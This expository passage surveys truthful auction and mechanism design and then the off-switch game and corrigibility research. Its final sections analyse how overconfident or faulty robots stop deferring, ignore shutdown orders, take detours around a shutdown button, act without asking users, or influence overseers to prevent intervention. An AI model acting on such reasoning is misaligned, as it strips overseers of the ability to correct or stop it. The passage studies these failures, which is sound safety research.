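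The southern station makes a profit of 1 from the time-out, but it couldn't have made more by bidding differently. Leaving earlier would have earned it nothing, staying in cannot push its offer up, and accepting an offer below 5 could only lead to a loss. No station can gain by bidding differently, whatever the pattern of time-outs. While a station remains in the auction, the commission learns only that it hasn't left, so its offers cannot depend on how much it values its licence. A time-out changes where the offers stop, but the station should still accept any offer above its value and refuse any offer below it.

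Truthfulness therefore depends on the rule that the commission never raises its offer to a station and lets the station leave whenever the offer falls. The commission can follow this rule perfectly even when its solver is unreliable.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

A station can see that honest bidding is best without understanding or trusting the commission's software. The economist Shengwu Li formalized this idea in 2017 as obvious strategy-proofness. Honesty is obviously dominant if, at every point where another strategy would first depart from it, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing.

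A station that bids honestly in the clock auction never ends up with a loss. If it instead leaves while the offer is at or above its value, it gains nothing. If it accepts an offer below its value, the best it can do is leave later without a loss. The worst result of honesty is therefore as good as the best result of either mistake.

A sealed-bid Vickrey auction is truthful but fails this test. Someone who bids above their value may win at a low price and make a profit, while an honest bidder may lose and get nothing. To see that honesty is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids under each possible set of rival bids. Milgrom and Segal suggest this may explain why people in laboratory experiments often bid dishonestly in Vickrey auctions for a single item, but bid honestly when the price rises openly and they only have to decide when to drop out.

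Obvious strategy-proofness also rules out the kind of collusion that defeats the greedy auction. In any group that plans to bid dishonestly, some member has to do so first, and that member can't gain from it, whatever the others do afterwards. A group therefore can't make all its members better off, although a station that isn't going to sell might still raise another station's price without losing anything.

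These results assume that each owner has one station and can only sell it or keep it. An owner of several stations may gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the offers for the others. Investors bought multiple stations in some markets, mostly after the commission's advisers had largely finished the design. Milgrom and Segal can't say how much this affected the auction's outcome, because the law keeps the bids secret.

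### How much value the clock auction lost

To measure the loss, Milgrom, Segal and two collaborators simulated auctions with 202 stations in and around New York, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They assumed each station had a separate owner who bid honestly. Across five simulations, the total value of the stations that went off the air was 0.8% to 10% above the minimum, and 5% above it on average. The clock auction also paid broadcasters 14% to 30% less than VCG would have, and 24% less on average.

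The clock auction could save money despite choosing worse outcomes because VCG can pay a lot when it buys stations that are only useful together. In the three-station example, suppose the middle station is worth 14 instead of 8. It leaves the clock auction first, when the base price reaches 7, and the outer stations sell for 7 each, for a total of 14. VCG also buys the outer stations, but pays 9 for the northern one and 8 for the southern one, for a total of 17. VCG's price for each is high because buying one lets the middle station broadcast only if the other sells too.

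On average, a VCG simulation took more than 90 days of processor time, while a clock auction simulation took about an hour and a half. A nationwide clock auction took about six hours. Nobody could compute the nationwide optimum, so the 5% figure applies only to the smaller problem.

The simulations also show that a weaker solver would have made the auction less efficient and more expensive, even though it would have given stations no more reason to lie. Leyton-Brown and colleagues replaced the specialized solver with a simple greedy check, which fails to find many workable assignments. In regional simulations, this increased their measure of efficiency loss by 26 to 70% and the commission's costs by 44 to 91%. In nationwide simulations, efficiency loss rose by 145 to 233% and costs by 228 to 299%. Ordinary time-outs did far less harm, partly because most of them occurred on problems that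 really were infeasible, where freezing the offer was correct anyway.

In less favourable settings a clock auction can lose much more. According to known results summarized in *Clock Auctions* (Zhang, 2025), an auctioneer that doesn't randomize and knows nothing about how bidders' values are distributed can guarantee at best a fraction of the optimal welfare that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the number of bidders n grows. Zhang also proves that finding the best clock auction for a known distribution of values is NP-complete, even with very simple limits on who can win together. The designer therefore also faces a hard optimization problem, but can settle for an approximate solution without giving bidders a reason to lie.

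### Appeals instead of lies

Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism keeps the VCG payments and can use any allocation algorithm. Under VCG payments, bidders lie only to steer the algorithm to a better allocation, so the mechanism lets them suggest improvements openly. Along with its report, each bidder may submit an appeal, a program that reads everyone's reports and proposes different ones to feed to the algorithm.

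The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and once more for each appeal. The auctioneer then compares all the resulting allocations using the *original* reports, chooses the best one and charges VCG payments for it. If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is at least as good as the one the algorithm would have found on its own.

In the three-bidder example, bidder 2 could report its real value of 9 and file an appeal asking the auctioneer to run the allocation again with 11 in place of 9. If bidder 3 values *b* at 9, the second run splits the items, and the auctioneer chooses the split because it is worth 18 instead of 10. If bidder 3 values *b* at 0.5, the split is worth 9.5, so the auctioneer keeps the original allocation, which is worth 10.

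| Bidder 3's value for *b* | Bidder 2's gain from honesty alone | Gain from lying under ordinary VCG payments | Gain from honesty with an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

A bidder gains as much by appealing as by lying when the lie would have worked, and loses nothing by appealing when the lie would have backfired. An appeal can also change the other bidders' reports, so it can find improvements that no single bidder could achieve by lying.

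This doesn't make honesty a dominant strategy in the usual sense, because Nisan and Ronen's own theorem still applies to the mechanism and there may always be a better report that the bidder hasn't thought of. They therefore define a weaker standard, feasible dominance, which an action meets if the bidder knows of no situation in which a different action would do better. They compare this to a chess match in which Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them. Nobody knows the best possible program, but Alice can reasonably submit hers if she can't think of any program Bob could submit that would make her wish she had chosen a different one.

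Nisan and Ronen prove that an honest, feasibly dominant action exists for bidders who have studied only the allocation algorithm and not the appeals that others might file. Such a bidder's knowledge amounts to a procedure for computing its preferred lie from the others' reports. The bidder reports honestly and includes that procedure in its appeal, which computes the lie, tests the allocations the lie would have produced and proposes the better one. The auctioneer then has every option that lying would have given it, plus the honest one, and judges them by the bidder's real values, so the bidder can't do better by lying.

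The proof assumes the appeal has enough time to run the bidder's procedure. But the auctioneer has to limit how long appeals run, since with n bidders it may have to run n of them. If a bidder can spend longer than the limit searching for lies, its appeal can't reproduce the search, and the theorem no longer applies to that bidder. With no limit, honesty together with the best possible appeal would be a dominant strategy, but the auctioneer would again have to solve the intractable problem.

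A bidder that knows what appeals its rivals usually make can also have reason to lie, since misreporting its values might make those appeals produce better allocations. Nisan and Ronen thought this unlikely, because the set of possible appeals is enormous and has no obvious structure, but they did not rule it out. They suggested that a further layer of appeals, which could modify the inputs to other bidders' appeals, might remove the incentive to lie.

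## What it costs to make an approximation algorithm truthful

Each truthful design so far relies on a special feature of the problem, such as bidders who want a single bundle or a set of outcomes small enough to search. A general method would turn any good approximation algorithm into an equally good truthful mechanism. Whether such a method exists depends on how strong a form of truthfulness the auctioneer wants.

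### Honesty best in every case

In a multi-unit auction the items are identical, so a bidder's value depends only on how many it gets. If nobody lies, a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) can come within any chosen fraction ε of the best welfare, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) explains that the standard scheme rounds each value down to a power of 1+ε. It therefore optimizes the rounded values, and a bidder may gain by exaggerating just enough to reach the next power of 1+ε.

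In *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2006) proved that a fast mechanism with VCG payments can guarantee half of the best welfare but no more. Such a mechanism must find the best allocation in a fixed set. If the set omits some split of the items between two bidders, and each wants exactly its share under that split, the mechanism can satisfy only one of them. To guarantee more than half, the mechanism must include every split in the set, and finding the best one then takes exponentially many queries to the bidders.

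How much approximation quality is lost depends on how bidders can value the items. If each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before, the auctioneer can pack the items into equal bundles and try every way of dividing the bundles among the bidders. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that this method comes within ε of the optimum. By contrast, *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) describes a variant of the multi-unit auction that has an FPTAS, but for which no fast deterministic truthful mechanism guarantees any fixed fraction of the optimum, whatever payments it uses.

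### Hiding an allocation from the auctioneer

A black-box conversion can run the algorithm on any reports and use the resulting allocations, but it has no access to the algorithm's code. *On the Impossibility of Black-Box Transformations in Mechanism Design* (Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier, 2011) studies problems in which each bidder's report is a single number. In these problems, truthful payments exist exactly when the algorithm is monotone, so the conversion only has to make it monotone. The paper proves that any fully general conversion must worsen some algorithm's worst-case guarantee by a factor that grows as a power of the number of bidders.

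Their construction has only three feasible allocations, and the auctioneer can't drop winners from any of them. *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* (Suksompong, 2017) allows the auctioneer to drop winners and proves a related result, that no fast conversion can always match the original algorithm's welfare on every set of reports. The proof relies on a good allocation that the conversion needs but can't find.

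In one example, 400 bidders each have a high or a low value for being served, with 200 in a front group, 100 in a middle group and 100 in a rear group. The algorithm serves the middle and rear groups for every set of reports except one. When everyone in the front and middle groups reports a high value and everyone in the rear group reports a low one, it serves 101 front bidders and the rear group.

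1. On the special reports, the exceptional allocation serves 101 high bidders and 100 low ones, while the usual one serves 100 of each. The converted mechanism must use the exceptional allocation to match the algorithm, so it serves nobody in the middle group.
2. Now one middle bidder switches to a low report, and the algorithm returns to its usual allocation. Monotonicity forbids the mechanism from serving this bidder, who lost with a high report. The usual allocation without this bidder is worth less than the algorithm achieves, so the mechanism must keep choosing its winners from the exceptional allocation.
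3. The same argument applies as more middle bidders switch, until 50 of them are low.

By then 150 bidders have low reports, and the algorithm returns only the usual allocation. To find the exceptional allocation, the conversion would have to raise the reports of exactly the right 50 of these bidders, and there are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of 50. It also has almost no chance of guessing enough of the 101 front winners.

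A conversion can do better if it uses more information about the problem. *Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2011) gives one that loses almost nothing when the problem is symmetric, meaning that a feasible allocation stays feasible when bidders trade places. The hiding trick would fail there, because if the auctioneer can serve some group of 201 bidders, it can serve any 201.

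### Honesty best on average over the auctioneer's coin flips

A randomized mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximizes each bidder's expected payoff over the mechanism's random choices, whatever the others report. This guarantee is weaker than before, since a bidder who dislikes risk might still prefer to lie. But it lets the auctioneer search a fixed set of lotteries over allocations instead of a fixed set of allocations. If the auctioneer finds the best lottery in that set exactly, VCG payments make the mechanism truthful in expectation.

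Dobzinski and Dughmi used this to remove the factor of 2 in multi-unit auctions. Their mechanism cancels the chosen allocation with a probability of at most ε that depends on the allocation. They chose these probabilities so that the auctioneer can quickly find the best of these lotteries, even though it can't do so for the best allocation.

*Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dughmi and Roughgarden, 2014) extended the idea to a large class of packing problems, such as choosing public projects within a budget. In these problems, removing something from a feasible solution always leaves a feasible solution. Any such problem with an FPTAS also has an exact algorithm that is fast on average over small random changes to the values. But optimizing the altered values is normally not truthful, for the same reason that rounding isn't.

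Suppose a city can afford only one of two projects, A and B, which residents value at 10 and 6 in total. Before seeing any reports, the city draws two small random percentages, say 2% for A and 5% for B. It scores each project at 90% of its value plus that percentage of the combined value of 16:

- A scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.02 × 16 = 9.32.
- B scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 16 = 6.20.

A score of 9.32 is the expected value of a lottery that builds A with probability 92%, B with probability 2% and nothing otherwise, since 0.92 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.32. A score of 6.20 is the expected value of a lottery that builds B with probability 95% and A with probability 5%. The lotteries depend only on the percentages drawn in advance, so if the city picks the higher score and runs the matching lottery, it has found the exact optimum among a fixed set of lotteries, using the residents' real values.

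In general, if v lists the values, x is a solution and P is the matrix of random changes, then

(Pv)ᵀx = vᵀ(Pᵀx).

The left side is the altered value of an ordinary solution, and the right side is the real value of an altered solution. Dughmi and Roughgarden choose P so that every altered solution is a lottery over feasible solutions. The resulting mechanism is truthful in expectation and within ε of the optimum.

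An auctioneer can't just accept the small errors of an ordinary FPTAS, because there may be no payment rule that makes such a scheme even approximately truthful, relative to what a bidder stands to gain by being honest.

Randomization doesn't help with every problem. Chawla and colleagues' impossibility result also covers truthfulness in expectation, and Dughmi and Roughgarden cite later proofs that for some combinatorial auctions, making an approximation algorithm truthful worsens its approximation, even with randomization.

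### Honesty best on average over the other bidders

A mechanism is Bayesian truthful if bidding honestly maximizes a bidder's expected payoff when the other bidders are honest and their values come from a known distribution. This standard is weaker because a better-informed bidder may still gain by lying. However, it allows much more general conversions.

Suppose a bidder's value for winning is equally likely to be 4 or 5, and the algorithm gives it a 70% chance of winning if it reports 4 but only 30% if it reports 5. No payments can make honest reporting the bidder's best choice at both values, because the extra chance of winning is worth more to the bidder when its value is 5.

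One repair is to resample. Whenever the bidder reports 4 or 5, the auctioneer picks one of the two at random and gives that to the algorithm. Both reports then win half the time, so payments can make truthful reporting optimal. Another repair is to swap the reports, so that a bidder who reports 5 gets the 70% chance. Either way, the algorithm still receives 4 and 5 equally often, so nothing changes on average for the other bidders. The bidder's expected value from the auction rises from 2.15 to 2.25 with resampling and to 2.35 with swapping.

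Matching extends the swap to bidders with complicated preferences. A bidder's type is its full set of values. The auctioneer draws two groups of types from the distribution and adds the bidder's reported type to the first. It then pairs each type in the first group with one in the second, maximizing the first group's total expected value, and gives the algorithm the type paired with the bidder's. Because the auctioneer finds the best pairing exactly, VCG payments make the pairing truthful, however poor the algorithm is.

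Computing the expected values exactly usually takes far too long, because each is an average over everything the others might report. Estimating them from samples makes the search inexact, which breaks the guarantee, as Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*. Suppose a pairing yields 1 with probability 0.2% and otherwise loses slightly more than 0.001, for an average gain of 0.001. With 500 samples, the auctioneer has a 37% chance of never seeing the gain and so rejecting the pairing. The auctioneer would always accept a pairing that yields 0.001 every time, although the two are worth the same on average.

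Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, avoid estimating the values. The simplest version of their method is a race between coins of unknown bias, in which the algorithm repeatedly picks a coin at random and flips it until one lands heads and wins. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 20%, the first wins exactly 75% of races, and the algorithm never has to measure either bias. A more elaborate race picks options with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. These probabilities exactly maximize a slightly different objective, expected value plus a bonus for randomness, so the race preserves truthfulness. The complete conversion is exactly Bayesian truthful and loses at most ε of welfare when bidders' values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

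The conversion's running time grows with the number of possible types. A buyer with one of two possible values for each of 50 goods has about 10¹⁵ possible types. In *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors*, Gergatsouli, Lucier and Tzamos (2019) proved that with n goods, any fast conversion must sometimes reduce expected welfare by a factor of about n^(1/4). Their example is a cloud company with one large client, who values many kinds of virtual machine independently. The company has an algorithm for deciding which machines it can supply together, but the pricing team can't see how it works.

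For bidders who each report a single number, Gergatsouli and colleagues proved a similar loss for conversions that search a fixed set of lotteries. They conjecture that no fast conversion can preserve average welfare and also make honesty each bidder's best strategy, whatever the others report.

Conversions also depend on the auctioneer wanting to maximize welfare. In scheduling, the aim may instead be for the last machine to finish as early as possible, and Chawla and colleagues showed that general conversions fail there even when only Bayesian truthfulness is required. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a 2023 proof showed that when n machines work at unrelated speeds, the best deterministic truthful mechanism can produce a schedule that takes n times as long as the optimal one.

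### From nearly truthful to exactly truthful

Many computed mechanisms are only ε-truthful, meaning that no type can raise its expected payoff by more than ε by lying. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, warn that bidders who meet repeatedly may find even these small gains, and that their responses can undo the mechanism's other properties.

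Matching can fix this too, if the auctioneer pairs types by their expected payoff after payment. But the new pairings may shift types toward cheaper outcomes and reduce the seller's revenue. An earlier method by Daskalakis and Weinberg therefore starts by discounting every price by a small fraction η.

To see why this helps, suppose a bidder prefers the outcome of some other report at the discounted prices. At the original prices, that outcome was better by at most ε. If its original price is lower by d, its discount is smaller by ηd, so the bidder prefers it only if ηd ≤ ε. Its price is therefore lower by at most ε/η. For n bidders, the total loss is at most a fraction η of revenue plus a term proportional to nε/η. Setting η = √ε balances the two terms. If the incentive to lie is 0.0001, the loss is at most about 1% of revenue plus an amount proportional to 0.01 per bidder.

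The original method required exact expected payoffs. Cai and colleagues use coin races to work from samples instead. Their method runs in polynomial time with a revenue loss proportional to n√ε, provided that each bidder can be left out of the outcome.

Conitzer and colleagues make a mechanism truthful without losing any welfare. They draw a graph of each bidder's types, with links showing which types would gain by imitating which others, then alternate between rotating outcomes among types and lowering payments until no type gains by lying. Revenue falls by at most ε for each possible type of each bidder. With ten types and an ε of 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.001 per bidder, but the bound is useless if there are millions of types. The method also requires the mechanism's exact expected outcomes.

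The guarantee is weaker if ε limits only the average gain from lying, because a rare type might still gain a lot. Conitzer and colleagues can still convert such a mechanism into a truthful one if all types are equally likely. But they prove that when the probabilities are unequal, a conversion can't always preserve welfare while losing only negligible revenue.

### Counting the messages

Truthfulness can also increase the number of bits that participants must exchange. Lower bounds on this number hold even if the participants have unlimited computing power. *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (2020) gives a multi-unit auction of m items in which finding the best allocation takes a number of bits proportional to log m, but any truthful mechanism that finds it needs a number proportional to m because it must also compute the payments.

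In combinatorial auctions with m items, the known gaps between truthful and non-truthful methods are large. With polynomial communication, non-truthful methods come within a factor of about √m of the optimum for general preferences, and within a factor of 2 if bidders are subadditive, meaning that they never value a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. The best known deterministic truthful mechanisms guarantee only factors of about m/log m for general preferences and √(m/log m) for subadditive bidders.

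These mechanisms use VCG payments. *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024) proved that no VCG-based mechanism can do substantially better. Some researchers conjecture that no deterministic truthful mechanism of any kind can. Qiu and Weinberg show that this is true if the auctioneer can only ask bidders for the values of particular bundles, but the conjecture is still open when bidders can send any messages.

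Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, proved the first gap for more than two bidders. They consider two subadditive bidders, who could together reach a welfare of c, and a third who wants only one bundle. The mechanism must offer the third bidder a price p without information on whether the other items would be useful to the first two.

- If the third bidder values the bundle at just over p, it buys. The remaining items may be almost worthless to the others, leaving a welfare of about p where c was possible.
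- If it values the bundle at just under p, it doesn't buy. The others might have reached c with the remaining items alone, so the optimum was c + p. With limited communication, the auctioneer may get only c/2 from them.

The best guarantee is therefore the smaller of p/c and (c/2)/(c + p). The two are equal when p is about 0.366c, so no price guarantees more than 36.6% of the optimum. Ron and colleagues turned this reasoning into a full proof. A non-truthful method guarantees 50%.

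This gap disappears in larger auctions. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) shows that with many bidders of these kinds, even non-truthful methods can guarantee only about a third of the optimum. That is less than 36.6%, so the earlier bound no longer separates non-truthful methods from truthful mechanisms.

The evidence is firmer for a stricter kind of truthfulness. When bidders exchange messages over several rounds, most researchers call a mechanism truthful if honesty is best whenever the others act consistently with some set of values. A dominant-strategy mechanism must keep honesty best even when rivals act arbitrarily, for instance by punishing a bidder for its opening message. Qiu (2026) proved in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* that, for general preferences and under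 standard conditions on payments, the factor of m/log m is the best that deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms can achieve with polynomial communication. Even for a class of preferences where VCG finds the exact optimum with polynomial communication, the stricter requirement forces a loss that grows with m.

Randomization narrows the gap considerably. *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) gives a mechanism for a broad class of subadditive bidders that comes within a factor proportional to log log m of the optimum, where m is the number of items. The mechanism relies mainly on posting a price for each item. Each bidder in turn buys whatever it likes best from what is left. Its own report doesn't affect the prices, so honesty is its best strategy whatever random choices the mechanism makes. For a million items, log log m is about 4, compared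 with 1,000 for √m, ignoring constant factors. It is still unknown whether a randomized truthful mechanism can achieve a constant factor.

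## Deferring to a human out of uncertainty about human preferences

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that this reason can disappear if the robot's goal is to do what a particular person wants and it is unsure what that is, because being switched off by that person is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. The proof depends on how likely the robot thinks it is that its plan is good and that the person will judge the plan correctly, so errors in the robot's beliefs matter most here.

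### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

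The robot counts the human's payoff as its own. A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. On average,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either. Waiting is therefore at least as good on average as either alternative, and it is strictly best if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

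Suppose a cleaning robot is 70% sure that the papers on a desk are rubbish. Throwing them out is worth 10 to their owner if the robot is right and −10 if it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected value of 4, while waiting has an expected value of 7, because the owner will stop the robot if the papers matter. Waiting is better by 3, so the robot will wait as long as its planning error is below 3.

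If the owner is rational, waiting is at least as good as acting even when the robot's probabilities are wrong, but overconfidence shrinks the advantage the robot sees in waiting. When it is 95% sure the action is good, it estimates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 9.5. At 100% the two are equal, so any small consideration can decide between them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if asking the human lowers the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. In the example, lowering the payoff for waiting by 1 would stop the robot from waiting at 95%, but not at 70%.

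### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.3 × p × 10 = 7 − 10p,

so the robot waits only if p is below 0.3. In general, a robot that thinks it is probably right will wait only if it considers the owner less likely to be wrong than itself. If it is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, it waits only if p is below 0.05.

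The table shows both robots with an owner who errs 10% of the time, when the papers are really rubbish 70% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting, by its estimate | Value of waiting, by its estimate | Choice | Chance of throwing out needed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (correct) | 4 | 6 | Wait | 3% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act | 30% |

The overconfident robot shares the owner's objective and plans perfectly. The belief error alone has removed its deference.

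With this owner, the robot's estimate of the probability that the papers are rubbish could rise from 70% to almost 90% without changing what it does. But if the owner erred 29% of the time, a rise to 72% would make the robot act without deferring. The owner's expected value would fall by only 0.1, but the chance of losing needed papers would rise from about 9% to 30%. Expected value barely changes because an owner who errs this often also stops the robot from throwing out a lot of rubbish. The robot can therefore stop deferring entirely with only a small loss of expected value.

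People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The margin in favour of waiting is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of approving the action rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge. The second is what it would lose if someone pressed the switch at random. Overconfidence makes σ² too small, which shrinks the first term. The margin should sometimes be negative. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs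 and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot that is certain about U has nothing to learn from a fallible human. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent that regards both its objective and its own competence as settled has an incentive to make human intervention less likely. It could do so without harming anyone, for example by influencing the people who have the power to intervene.

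### Errors the robot cannot doubt

The overconfident cleaning robot still gives some probability to being wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes errors after which a robot gives no probability to being wrong. A robot chooses between a safe course worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The robot is meant to learn about θ from the human's orders. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. The risky course then looks worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the robot learns about θ can change its choice.

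In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever orders they give. Letting the human order a shutdown partway through the risky course doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. Carey notes that a mistaken prior can cause the same problem. If the robot is certain from the start that θ is 0, no order will change that belief.

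Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe course and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This arrangement is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will take a route where the shutdown button doesn't work if one is available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down and accomplish nothing. Rewarding shutdown with the value the robot expects from continuing works if the detour is slightly worse for the robot than the direct route, but not if it is slightly better, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts.

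Checking the robot's predictions may not reveal the fault either. Suppose the robot obeys every order during a trial period and gains independence only if it predicts the orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats two actions as one and always performs the worse of them. Its predictions look perfect because it can't tell the two orders apart. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the test and then never shuts down.

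Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The module must be able to override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if the system's reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. Verifying a small module is much more realistic than verifying everything a robot believes. But the incentive conditions apply to the rest of the system, which fails to meet them in Carey's own examples with a detour. One attempt to meet them is to design systems that rank shutdown above every other goal.

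In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) specify the desired behaviour without assuming that the agent has accurate beliefs or plans well. The agent always shuts down on request and makes sure that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse, given what the human knows. Shutting down must also do no harm on average. They prove that such an agent can't leave the human worse off on average, since it shuts down in the harmful cases, and in the others continuing is at least as good as shutting down. This guarantee weakens gradually. If the agent fails to shut down in a fraction δ of cases, the average loss is at most δ times the largest loss one failure can cause. But the proof gives no method for building such an agent, and Carey and Everitt reported that no known algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of simple examples.

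### Robots that know more than the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

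| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best strategy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because the code might have been modern. The best policy runs code without asking the user half the time, even though the user is rational and the assistant's probabilities are exact.

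If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. Smaller improvements in what the user can see or what the assistant can say can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks. If the user sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct cases where allowing the assistant one more possible message turns it from always asking to almost never asking. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found that in a game with two robots, a robot sometimes becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational.

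Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so bypassing the user may do harm even though it raises the payoff in these examples. Finding the best joint policy for the human and the assistant is also NP-hard, so real pairs will often use a different one. They therefore also study a simpler human, who learns nothing from the assistant's decision to ask, paired with an assistant that responds to this human as well as possible. A computer can find these policies quickly, and giving the human more information can still make the assistant ask less often. The theorems don't cover an assistant that falls short of the best response, and such an assistant might defer either more or less often.

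### Solving assistance games approximately

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward but only the human knows what it is. The reward at each step, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the situation s, the human's action aᴴ, the assistant's action aᴿ and the goal θ, which the assistant has to infer from what the human does. Both try to maximize the expected discounted total of these rewards. Researchers proposed such games in 2014 and again in 2016, when they called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the assistant can also block or cause its own shutdown.

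Finding an exact solution is intractable because the assistant must plan for every goal the human might have and everything it might later learn. Most earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an approximate solver for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In the game, the assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

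With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search algorithm uses these estimates to simulate the results of different actions.

Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and saved the human about 65 of 245 building actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

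Laidlaw and colleagues did not test deference to shutdown. Their assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the human has no off switch. The assistant did learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the assistant would let someone stop it when it was confident that the person was mistaken.

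The experiments do show how approximation can distort the two probabilities that determine deference. The network's predictions of the goal tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to counteract this. Simulated humans that played almost optimally were poor predictors of real people, and training with them produced the worst assistants. An assistant may defer too much if it overestimates how rational people are, and may defer too little if it underestimates how rational they are.

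Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the standard method slightly more helpful. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

### Would better calibration restore deference?

Defenders of this approach can reply that the problem is overconfidence, not basing deference on uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. The remedy would be to calibrate the agent so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

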